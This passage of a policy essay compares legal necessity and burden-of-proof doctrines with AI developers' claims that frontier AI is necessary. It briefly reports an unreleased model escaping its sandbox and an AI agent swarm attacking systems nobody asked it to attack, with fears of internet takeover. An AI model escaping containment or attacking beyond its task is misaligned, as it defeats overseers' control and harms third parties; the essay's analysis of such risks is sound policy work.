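American law puts a similar burden on developers who want to build on wetlands. Under the Clean Water Act, they need a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers to fill a wetland, and the Corps must refuse if a practicable alternative would do less harm to the aquatic environment. The current rule, eCFR's *Restrictions on discharge*, defines a practicable alternative as one that is available and feasible given its cost, existing technology and logistics. This can include land that the developer doesn't own but could reasonably obtain.

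The rule also contains two presumptions about projects that do not need to be in a wetland, such as shopping malls. The Corps presumes that practicable alternatives elsewhere are available, "unless clearly demonstrated otherwise", and that those alternatives would do less harm. The developer of such a project therefore loses if it presents no evidence about other sites.

*Appropriate Level of Analysis Required for Evaluating Compliance*, a memorandum from the Environmental Protection Agency and the Army, confirms that the applicant bears the burden of proof and that the Corps must refuse a permit if there is too little information. But it tells officials to require less analysis when the likely damage is smaller. Someone building a driveway may not have to look at other locations, whereas a project that would do substantial harm needs a thorough study. Whether an alternative is too expensive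 depends mainly on the normal cost of that kind of project, not on the applicant's wealth.

One dispute under this rule was about the date on which an alternative site had to be available. In December 1983, a developer called Pyramid bought Sweedens Swamp, a wetland of about 50 acres in South Attleboro, Massachusetts. It applied in August 1984 for permission to build a mall there. There was a suitable dry site in North Attleboro, but a competitor had begun buying options on it on July 1, 1983. If the Corps considered only the sites available when Pyramid applied, Pyramid could argue that there was no alternative left.

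At first, Pyramid argued instead that the North Attleboro site had too little traffic and poor road access and that department stores doubted it would work. A consultant hired by the Corps found that a mall was feasible on either site, though the area could support only one. The Corps' regional office recommended refusing the permit, but national headquarters decided to grant it, largely because Pyramid had offered to create 36 acres of wetland in a gravel pit. The EPA then vetoed the permit, using a power it had exercised only a handful of times. It was not convinced that the artificial wetland would succeed and found that the North Attleboro site could have been available when Pyramid was choosing where to build.

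Pyramid challenged the veto and lost two to one in the Second Circuit's *Bersani v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1988). The majority held that the EPA could consider the alternatives that existed when Pyramid entered the market. Judge Timbers reasoned that the rule is meant to discourage developers from choosing wetlands, so it has to affect them while they are choosing. If only the date of the application mattered, a developer could ignore a dry site, wait for someone else to take it and then report that none was left. The EPA's approach also protects developers, because a site that becomes available after they choose does not count against them.

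Pyramid said it did not start looking for a site until September 1983, after its competitor had bought the first options. The EPA thought the search had started in the spring. When the agency asked for more information about the search, Pyramid first refused and then said that none existed. The majority did not think the exact date was decisive. The competitor did not acquire all its options until June 1984, and Pyramid could have offered to buy them but never did. A developer that must prove a site was unavailable will have trouble doing so if it never asked to buy it.

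Judge Pratt, dissenting, thought the EPA should consider the alternatives that exist when it decides. He thought the law was meant to protect valuable wetlands, not to punish developers for their past choices. Under the majority's rule, Pyramid could not build on the swamp, but a second developer who arrived after the dry site had gone could apply to build the same mall there. Perhaps Pyramid could then buy the mall from the second developer. Pratt also asked when a company enters a market, since it might be when it first thinks of building in the area or when it first makes an offer on land.

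His example is good because the swamp is worth the same whoever fills it in. But Pratt's rule gives developers little reason to look for a dry site early. An agency could instead refuse a permit if a practicable alternative site existed on either date. That would protect more wetlands, though the majority thought it unfair to hold a developer to a site it could not have considered.

During the lawsuit, newspapers reported that Pyramid intended to join its competitor in building a mall in North Attleboro, which weakens the claim that no alternative was left.

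### Personal data and AI models

AI developers already have to consider less intrusive alternatives when they train models on personal data in the EU. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for using such data. Developers that have not asked for people's consent often rely on "legitimate interests". They must then identify a legitimate interest, show that using the data is necessary for it, and check that people's interests and rights do not outweigh it.

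In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, explained how these steps apply to AI in its Opinion 28/2024. At the necessity step, a regulator should ask whether using the data would serve the developer's interest and whether there is a less intrusive way to serve that interest. If the developer could achieve its purpose with a model that involves no personal data, using personal data is not necessary. Even a developer that needs some personal data may be using too much.

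The developer must be able to demonstrate all this, because the GDPR makes whoever decides how to use personal data responsible for proving compliance. It should therefore keep a record of the alternatives it considered.

In a case two months earlier, the alternative was simple. The Dutch tennis federation had sold members' details to sponsors, including a gambling company. The Court of Justice pointed out that the federation could have told its members beforehand and asked whether they agreed. A developer that copies text from millions of websites would find it much harder to ask everyone.

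The necessity step is easier to pass than the REACH test in one respect, because the board counts an alternative only if it is reasonably available and would achieve the purpose "just as effectively". That is close to the threshold that the Court of Justice rejected for pigments. The third step partly offsets this, since a small gain in performance may not justify a large intrusion on privacy.

In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. The court accepted that no less intrusive method would be equally effective, because training requires a great deal of data and nobody could reliably anonymize all of it. Urgent proceedings like these leave little time for experiments such as training a smaller model without the posts and measuring how much worse it is.

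In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding an article to the GDPR to confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interests when they build and run AI systems. The proposal kept the requirement that the use of data be necessary. That requirement concerns intrusions on privacy, so a developer can meet it with a model that is dangerous for other reasons.

### Breaking the law to prevent something worse

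Criminal law applies a similar idea to people who have already acted. A hiker who breaks into an empty cabin to avoid freezing to death in a blizzard has committed a crime, but she can plead necessity. The defense fails if she could have walked to an open shelter nearby.

The leading American case on alternatives is *United States v. Bailey* (1980). Four prisoners escaped from the District of Columbia jail and stayed free for between one month and three and a half months. At trial, they blamed conditions in the jail, including fires, threats and beatings by guards. The Supreme Court held that necessity and duress, a related defense for people acting under threats, both fail if there was "a reasonable, legal alternative to violating the law". Escape is a continuing crime, so even a prisoner who had to run from a fire needs evidence of a genuine effort to surrender once the danger has passed.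 The prisoners had too little evidence of this for the jury to consider either defense.

They had failed to meet a burden of production. Legal systems generally put that burden on the accused, since prosecutors cannot be expected to disprove every possible emergency. They differ more on the burden of persuasion. In *Dixon v. United States* (2006), a woman said she had bought guns illegally because her boyfriend threatened to kill her or hurt her daughters. The Supreme Court held that she had to prove duress by a preponderance of the evidence, and lower federal courts generally treat necessity the same way. California also makes the accused prove necessity, including the lack of an adequate legal alternative.

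In New York, England and Canada, once there is enough evidence to raise the necessity defense, the prosecution must disprove it beyond a reasonable doubt. This burden is lighter than it sounds, because the accused has to explain why nothing lawful would have worked, and the prosecution can defeat the defense by showing one reasonable alternative, such as an open shelter nearby.

A person can also cause the emergency that leaves her without alternatives, and courts and legislatures then have to decide how much her earlier conduct matters. Suppose a farmer carelessly burns some brush and the fire spreads toward a town. The only way to stop it is to burn a neighbor's barn to clear a firebreak. Destroying the barn is plainly better than losing the town, but the farmer is claiming a necessity that her own carelessness created.

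The Model Penal Code, a set of model criminal laws that the American Law Institute published in 1962, has a compromise for such cases. Someone who recklessly or negligently brought about the emergency loses the defense only for crimes that require no more than that kind of fault. If the farmer knew the brush fire was dangerous and lit it anyway, he was reckless, and he could be guilty of recklessly destroying the barn but not of a crime that requires an intention to destroy it. If he was only negligent, he would lose the defense only for crimes of negligence. The same limit applies to someone who was careless in judging whether the act was necessary.

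Some jurisdictions are stricter. New York requires that the emergency arose "through no fault of the actor", and California denies the defense to anyone who substantially contributed to the emergency. Read literally, these rules might leave the farmer with no defense for saving the town.

In *Perka v. The Queen* (1984), the crew of a ship carrying cannabis from Colombia toward Alaska came ashore on Vancouver Island after engine trouble and bad weather. They said they had landed only to save the ship and themselves. The Supreme Court of Canada held that smuggling did not automatically rule out the necessity defense, because the crew's crime had not caused the storm. The defense would fail, however, if they should have foreseen that their actions would probably lead to an emergency in which they had to break the law. The court ordered a new trial because the judge had not told the jury to consider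 whether there was a reasonable legal alternative.

In *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense* (1985), Paul Robinson argued that courts should judge the two acts separately. The farmer should keep his defense for burning the barn, since anyone would want him to do it, but he should answer for starting the fire according to how much he was at fault at the time. This is better than the stricter rules, which threaten to punish him for choosing the lesser harm. Under this approach, a good reason for the second act does not excuse the first. A company could face the same objection if it helped start the race it now says it cannot leave.

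## What AI developers say their work is necessary for

AI developers repeatedly make four claims of necessity in essays and announcements. They say that they cannot leave the race, that the world needs advanced AI to cure diseases, that safety researchers need to study the most capable models, and that defenders need those models before attackers get them. Nobody holds developers to a standard of proof there, and they often don't explain why no safer alternative would work, which is the first thing a judge would ask.

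### Curing diseases

Dario Amodei wrote in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI could "cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years". He is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. He wrote that he feels the urgency personally because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they pointed to faster scientific discovery, new treatments and better defenses against cyberattacks.

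The argument is that disease kills many people, advanced AI could prevent many of those deaths, and no safer path would prevent as many deaths or prevent them as soon, so developers should build advanced AI. Someone could make the same argument about pandemics or climate change. Amodei and Altman focus mainly on what AI could do. But showing that advanced AI is necessary also requires ruling out alternatives such as ordinary medicine and public health, AI no more capable than today's, and the same advanced AI built more slowly.

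Developers can cite what their models already do. Anthropic's Public Benefit Report (2026) describes Claude designing small proteins that bind to chosen targets, an early step in making a drug that usually takes a specialist weeks or months per target. During an outbreak of a rare strain of Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the World Health Organization's Africa office has used Claude to cut the time needed to write a situation report from up to a day to under an hour. In Burkina Faso, an aid team asked Claude to turn clinic registers into digital dashboards, which revealed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases.

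Existing models did all of this, however, and nobody needs a more dangerous one to digitize a clinic's records. Altman and Brockman's argument has the same problem, since they list present achievements and conclude that somebody must build something smarter. They could answer that people might have called the models of 2023 good enough too, and would then have missed everything later models added. That is a fair answer, but it relies on a prediction that the trend will continue. It also doesn't show for which diseases progress depends on a smarter model and for which it depends on money or clinical trials.

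In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts AI's great potential more than he argues for it. *What if we just didn't build AGI*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about artificial general intelligence, objects that Amodei overlooks competition between countries when he hopes for a globally coordinated and fairly shared technology.

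Delay is harder for developers to rule out as an alternative than ordinary medicine or weaker AI, because it would still bring the cures eventually. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. The delay would harm anyone who died in the meantime of a disease that superintelligence could have cured.

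Suppose that advanced AI would prevent *d* deaths a year and that *N* people are alive. A delay of *t* years would then lead to *t* × *d* deaths that AI would have prevented. If the delay lowers the probability that AI kills everyone by *r*, it saves *r* × *N* lives in expectation, which is more than the number lost whenever *r* is greater than *td*/*N*. With an invented figure of 10 million deaths prevented a year and a population of 8 billion, a two-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than 0.25 percentage points. A ten-year delay would have to cut it by more than 1.25 points.

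These sums ignore future generations, and nobody knows the true value of *r*. But they show that a developer that cites cures to justify its work has to say how dangerous the work is, as well as how useful. Amodei wrote in the same essay that an extra year or two, if developers used it to make AI safer, could "greatly reduce the risk" of something going seriously wrong.

The claim about disease is mostly empirical. Researchers can measure what models of different ability contribute to medicine, and the results depend little on how well a developer behaves.

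### Studying the most capable models

Anthropic gave its fullest argument for building dangerous models in order to study them on March 8, 2023. In Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company said that safety researchers need to work on "frontier" models, meaning the most capable ones, and offered four reasons:

1. Many of the most serious problems might arise only in systems close to human ability.
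2. Some safety methods work only on large models. One example is Constitutional AI, in which a model helps to train itself by criticizing its own answers against written principles.
3. Researchers need to know how these methods, and the models themselves, change as models grow.
4. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to prove it.

Anthropic conceded that researchers could in theory learn what they need from smaller models, but did not believe this was true in practice. Its conclusion holds only if researchers also could not learn what they need by studying existing models or by getting access to models that others have built.

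The reasons do not all support building the next model. If a method needs a model of a certain size, any model at least that large will do. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that AI was surpassing people "in domain after domain", so systems close to human ability already exist. The third reason applies again to every new model, because however capable the newest one is, the next might behave differently. It therefore gives developers no point at which to stop.

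Amodei's essay of September 2026 contains the latest version of the argument. He wrote that calls for a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI, and that studying them for this purpose would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

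This supports what Anthropic said in 2023, since researchers could not study today's models if nobody had built them. But it weakens the case for building more capable models soon. Researchers who can learn an almost endless amount from today's models do not obviously need more dangerous ones to study, and Amodei himself wants more time before models reach critical levels of ability.

Shared access would reduce the number of companies that need their own frontier models, though someone would still have to build one. Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators, from groups such as the testing organization METR, roughly the access its employees have, and the company has begun working with some. But evaluators who check a company's safety practices may not be free to run large experiments of their own. *The Checklist*, an essay from inside Anthropic, argues that the company's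 safety work "depends in large part on our access to frontier technology", which a shortage of computing power or a botched training run could threaten.

Critics answer that companies with this motive make the danger arrive sooner. In an online discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, one commenter wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic, which both presented themselves as careful about safety, were speeding up AI by racing each other. The commenter added that the companies would likely reply that large models are very expensive and the money has to come from somewhere. That reply shows a need for money more than a need to sell frontier models, and a government could in principle supply the money. Anthropic's history suggests that research can be separated from sales. The company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research before offering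 it to the public.

Building a frontier model to learn whether it is dangerous may itself be dangerous. Anthropic described a pessimistic scenario in which nobody can make very advanced AI safe, and warned that this scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. Developers could then discover the danger too late. The company said it should always act as if it might be in this scenario unless it had enough evidence that it was not. A company that follows this rule has accepted something close to a burden of persuasion, because it must treat doubt about safety as a reason not to build.

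Whether researchers can learn the same things from smaller or existing models is an empirical question. But this claim also depends on the developer's own conduct, because a frontier model makes people safer only if the developer uses it for safety research and shares the findings.

### Leading because others will build it anyway

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he had called the passage to powerful AI "inevitable".

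The argument that careful developers should build advanced AI and try to stay ahead depends on three assumptions: that others will build it whatever a careful developer does, that the result will be better if careful developers lead, and that no agreement or slowdown would produce an even better result.

Amodei calls his strategy a "Race to the Top", in which a responsible company attracts staff and customers, and its rivals copy it to compete. He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When people accept jobs at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

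But Amodei admits that, although the strategy works better for the leading company, "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic pulls its rivals toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety, and that this is a bad trade if even the best safety practices are inadequate. Amodei also admits that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead, which suggests that following close behind the leader would be safer. Amodei could reply that a follower has less influence. Even CA23 (2026), a critic of the company, grants in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, but expects it to have a lead of less than a month to spend on safety when it matters most.

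Roger Dearnaley gives the best short defense of staying in the race in a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Suppose AI has an 80 percent chance of going well if a careful company builds it quickly, and a 60 percent chance if anyone else does. If only the careful company stops, the chance falls by 20 points.

The calculation is right, but it compares only two options. Suppose an agreed slowdown would raise the chance to 90 percent, but a company that paused to negotiate one and failed would fall far enough behind to lower the chance to 70 percent. Pausing to negotiate is then better than racing if the talks are more likely than not to succeed. If the failed attempt lowered the chance only to 78 percent, the talks would need just over a one in six chance of success. The choice therefore depends heavily on how far a company falls behind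 by slowing down.

Two companies have tested this on a small scale. In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) and protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

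The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*), though Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. The figure is so small partly because Anthropic's other research continues.

Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop the next one, and committed Anthropic to a 14-day version as an experiment. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate how much such waits would delay superintelligence. They point out that researchers would continue working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Like Lifland, they used the AI Futures Project's model, so the two sets of results are not independent.

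| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
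| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The two-to-three-day estimate supports the developers in one way, because it suggests that a brief delay by one company does little to slow the arrival of danger. But if Anthropic reaches dangerous capabilities only a few days later, it also loses little of its lead, which makes it harder to argue that a careful company would lose too much by slowing down. The value of the six weeks depends on what Anthropic does with them, which outsiders cannot easily check. Another commenter on the announcement asked whether the company might have been busy with a later stage of training anyway.

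OpenAI has also slowed down without an agreement. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Altman and Brockman later wrote that they had paused training and testing of their most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost".

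Their post of November 30 went further and proposed that AI companies agree on limits. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the proposal's two principles. Under the first, limits on how capable superintelligence may be relative to people can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Under the second, a company should have to show it has enough safeguards before it passes each threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

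OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model that always gives the actual next word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it one half has a perplexity of 2. Companies could compare scores on the same text fairly easily, but a score is weak evidence of whether a model is safe. Altman and Brockman did not propose where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

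The proposal is incomplete, but it makes the third assumption harder to defend. A developer that tells its rivals to agree on limits cannot easily say that agreement is impossible, although it can say that none exists yet. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government help.

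China is the bigger obstacle. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) reported in September that China had called the idea a "Cold War tactic". Lifland thinks this is a reason to try harder, because he expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing.

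Amodei replies that a pause risks letting an authoritarian state develop powerful AI first. Lifland's plan allows for that danger, but it depends on noticing in time that the talks have failed and on still having a lead when they do. A pause in all research would also give up far more of that lead than a six-week delay to one training run. But developers who have never tried such talks have little evidence that the talks would fail.

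Developers also disagree about whether the world needs a careful leader. OpenAI says in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that the future is safer if power is widely distributed and more people can help build defenses. A company could believe this and still want to lead, but it would need a reason other than the world's need for a careful leader.

The claim that others will build AI anyway is mainly strategic, because its truth depends on how rivals and governments respond to one another. It also depends on the claimant being more careful than the company that would otherwise lead. If leading companies speed up the rest, the necessity they claim is partly self-created, as it was for the farmer who carelessly lit the fire.

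### Finding weaknesses before attackers do

In November 2026, Amodei wrote that well-directed AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. The fuller argument is that AI will help attackers find serious weaknesses, that defenders must find them first, and that only the strongest models will find them in time, so responsible developers should have those models before attackers do. To rule out safer alternatives, developers would have to show that defenders could not protect themselves with existing models, or by replacing vulnerable systems before anybody finds their flaws.

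Some evidence came on December 5, five days after Amodei published that essay. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had independently discovered flaws in parts of the cryptography that keeps the internet secure. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they existed long before anyone noticed them. The companies had reported them to the US government and said the flaws were not an immediate threat to the public. They did not say which encryption methods were affected.

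The government's warnings were less consistent. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency, saw no immediate and widespread threat. On the same day, the agency issued a separate notice calling the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat* (2026) interprets the companies' statement as a strong sign that no collapse was imminent, though the companies still recommended moving to new encryption faster.

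The remedy did not require advanced AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology already had standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers. These standards rest on different mathematics, and the weaknesses do not affect them. A bank that had switched to them out of concern about quantum computers would also have protected itself from these weaknesses.

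Still, knowing about a flaw can make people act sooner. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish their own switch several years from now, but have moved it up to the first half of 2027. If two of the world's most technically skilled companies were in no hurry before the discovery, a general warning about quantum computers probably wouldn't have hurried anyone else. The companies have a good point that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

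How much that time is worth depends on when attackers would have found the same weaknesses. If they would have needed ten years, the old timetable might have been good enough, and the main result of the research is a dangerous secret that two companies now have to guard. If they would have needed one year, the warning could prevent enormous harm. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind, which suggests that attackers would have found the weaknesses soon. Because two companies made the discovery separately, one company probably could not have prevented it by holding back. But both have models at the frontier, so this does not show what would have happened if both had slowed down.

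Outsiders cannot tell whether an older model could have found the same flaws, because the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Anyone claiming to need the strongest models has to rule that possibility out. The companies have good reason to withhold these details, but the result resembles the government's secret evidence in national-security cases.

The Rupture Brief makes a different criticism, that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two AI companies and the officials they consult. In their statement, the companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is a convincing reason to keep testing cryptography, but a weaker reason to build ever more capable models, because models that can find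 weaknesses can also help attackers exploit them. The companies seem to recognize this risk, since they are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

Defenders may be worse off for having their strongest model if they cannot control it, because AI can attack systems without a human attacker. In September, Amodei described an incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that were unrelated to its task and that nobody had asked it to attack. The incident involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei said the attack did little damage, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

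The claim is more convincing for ordinary software than for cryptography. Anthropic reports that defenders used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used programs before attackers could exploit them. There are no flawless programs to replace the faulty ones, so somebody has to find and fix each flaw. But the defenders needed a capable model before the attackers had one. A developer can arrange that by giving defenders access to a new model several months before anyone else, and making the model more powerful does not by itself increase their advantage.

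How capable a model must be to find a given flaw is an empirical question. The length of the defenders' head start depends partly on how fast rivals catch up, which is a strategic question, and partly on how well the developer protects the model's weights, because their theft would end the head start immediately.

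## Whether AI developers should have to show that safer paths would fail

A developer that claims necessity in an essay loses little if readers are unconvinced, but under a legal burden of persuasion it would lose its case whenever doubt remained about a safer path. The usual reasons for placing this burden on a party are that it acts on people without their consent, knows the most about the alternatives, would rather not find any, and could make permanent mistakes. Lawyers and ethicists developed this reasoning for health officers, governments and polluters, and not all of the reasons apply equally well to AI developers.

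### People who never agreed to the risk

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) describes a taxi driver who reaches a canal bridge that has begun to lift and asks the family in the back whether to try to jump it. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström points out that the driver at least asks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives a dangerous model might put at risk.

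Häggström argues for collective consent rather than a veto for everyone, which would in effect ban any project that affects many people and stop technological progress. People would give this consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. In his view, nothing like that had happened by August 2025.

People who cannot refuse a risk can still demand a good reason for it. Childress and colleagues set five conditions for public-health measures that override liberty, privacy or other moral claims. One is that officials should explain the measure to the people affected, giving reasons those people could in principle accept. The measure must also be likely to work, do more good than harm, be necessary, and infringe moral claims as little as possible.

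The necessity condition adds to a comparison of benefits and harms, because a measure can do more good than harm and still be wrong if a gentler one was available. Some of the ten authors thought the word "necessity" was too strong, but the condition's purpose was to stop officials from relying on effectiveness and net benefit alone.

This reasoning applies fairly well to AI developers. People whom a new model might kill could reasonably ask why the company needs a model this powerful this soon. Allen and Selgelid (2017), in *Necessity and least infringement conditions in public health ethics*, argue that necessity and least infringement, which Childress and colleagues treat as separate conditions, are logically equivalent. If they are right, a company that needs some advanced model has not shown that its model is necessary when a less dangerous one would do.

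A health officer who detains a patient certainly takes away his liberty, whereas a developer imposes only a chance of harm, and people impose small risks on strangers whenever they drive. Häggström accepts that some risks are too small to matter. But he puts the current risk of extinction from AI in double-digit percentages, and thinks developers should have to show convincingly that it is small before they release a model. The duty to justify a risk therefore depends on how serious the risk is, and someone has to decide at what level of risk the duty begins.

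### What developers know and would rather not find out

In 1973, New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to stop France from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the Pacific. The court closed the case in 1974 because France had undertaken to stop, but it let New Zealand return if the basis of the judgment changed. New Zealand did so in 1995, when France began a new series of underground tests there. According to the United Nations' *Request for an Examination of the Situation*, the judges dismissed the request by 12 votes to 3 because the earlier judgment had concerned only atmospheric tests.

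In a dissent at the International Court of Justice (1995), Judge Christopher Weeramantry argued that the ordinary burden of proof works badly when the party causing the danger holds most of the evidence. New Zealand said France had allowed only three limited scientific investigations at Mururoa, one of the two nuclear test sites, and none at the other, where the larger explosions had taken place. France replied that the tests were safe and that Mururoa was less radioactive than Paris.

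Weeramantry saw two ways to handle the problem. The court could ask New Zealand for a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to establish a danger unless France rebutted it, or it could presume the danger unless France proved that the tests were safe. He thought international law supported the presumption well enough for the court to use it, but he did not need it because he found that New Zealand had made a prima facie case.

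Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, extend this argument to AI, arguing that international law obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They also think it logical to make developers bear the burden of proof, since a developer should fully understand the threat from a product before putting it on the market. They concede that reversing the burden of proof does not yet have enough international support. In a 2010 ruling on a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach does not by itself reverse the burden.

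Weeramantry's argument is therefore not the law, and it is somewhat weaker for AI than for nuclear tests. France could study its own test sites, but a developer may not know what its model can do until long after release. Häggström notes that people keep discovering new abilities in frontier models for many months. Still, the developer can run experiments that outsiders cannot, so it is better placed to find out.

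The argument that the burden of proof should fall on whoever knows most works less well for alternatives than for safety. A developer knows better than anyone how much its smaller models can do and which safety experiments it has not tried. But it does not know better than a diplomat whether China would sign a treaty, or better than a doctor whether cheap drugs would save more lives than a new protein. Under that rule, the developer would have to prove claims about its own models and research, while governments and critics would supply much of the evidence on other alternatives.

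Weeramantry also quotes United Nations guidelines from 1987, under which an environmental impact assessment should describe practical alternatives to a project, where appropriate, and compare their effects with the project's. Describing alternatives is much easier than proving that they would all fail, and it gives critics something specific to challenge.

The developer's motives are another reason for suspicion. A company that sells access to its most capable model could lose money if a weaker one turned out to be good enough, so it has little reason to find out. The company that wanted to build a mall in a Massachusetts swamp never offered to buy the dry site nearby. Putting the burden of persuasion on the developer gives it a reason to look for alternatives, because it loses if nobody has looked.

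This reason applies fully to AI developers, even honest ones, because people who have spent years on a project tend to find reasons to continue it. Critics have interests too, and someone who dislikes AI for other reasons can easily name many safer paths, so it is fair to ask for at least some evidence that a proposed path would work.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Weeramantry also worried about permanence. Some by-products of nuclear tests have half-lives of more than 20,000 years, and he thought the court should act as a trustee for people not yet born. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, an international statement of environmental principles, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Druzin and colleagues apply this principle to AI. They point out that even Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar and well-known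 critic of precaution, makes an exception for possible catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

A government that wrongly delays a safe model can lift the delay later, but a company that builds a model it cannot control may be unable to undo the harm. Childress and colleagues describe a fairly light burden of moral proof, a good-faith belief with supportable reasons. That burden suits an officer who can release a patient next month, but a decision that nobody can reverse calls for stronger evidence.

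But delay can also do irreversible harm, because people may die of curable diseases in the meantime, though wrongly going ahead might kill everybody. The argument from irreversibility therefore supports a necessity burden only for work that might cause a catastrophe, and gives little support for imposing one on the developer of an ordinary chatbot.

### Proposals to make developers prove safety

Most proposals that put a burden of proof on AI developers concern safety and do not mention necessity. In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil and colleagues (2024) propose that regulators set a maximum acceptable probability for each kind of catastrophe and that developers show they stay below it. The paper's illustrative limits include 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock that catches society unprepared. A developer could support its case by testing what a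 model does, examining its internal workings, or explaining how training made it safe. It could also show that it has good security and emergency plans. The paper draws on nuclear power, where reactor designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, also want developers to demonstrate safety, with a margin for error. They cite a survey in which 51 to 78 percent of AI experts agreed that third parties should set the limits. They consider some risks intolerable whatever the benefit, and would have regulators weigh only lesser risks against benefits.

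A safety burden and a necessity burden can lead to opposite answers. Suppose a model is allowed at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of helping someone carry out a biological attack.

| Model | Chance of helping an attack | Would something safer do the job? | Safety burden | Necessity burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes advertisements | 1 in 200,000 | Yes, a weaker model | Met | Not met |
| Designs a vaccine during a deadly pandemic | 1 in 1,000 | No | Not met | Met |

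Stopping the advertising model may seem odd because it poses only a tiny danger, and that is a good reason not to require developers to prove necessity for every product. The vaccine model is a harder case. Under the kind of absolute limit Raman and her colleagues favor, if the limit marked an intolerable risk, a developer could not justify the model by claiming it was necessary, however many people the pandemic was killing.

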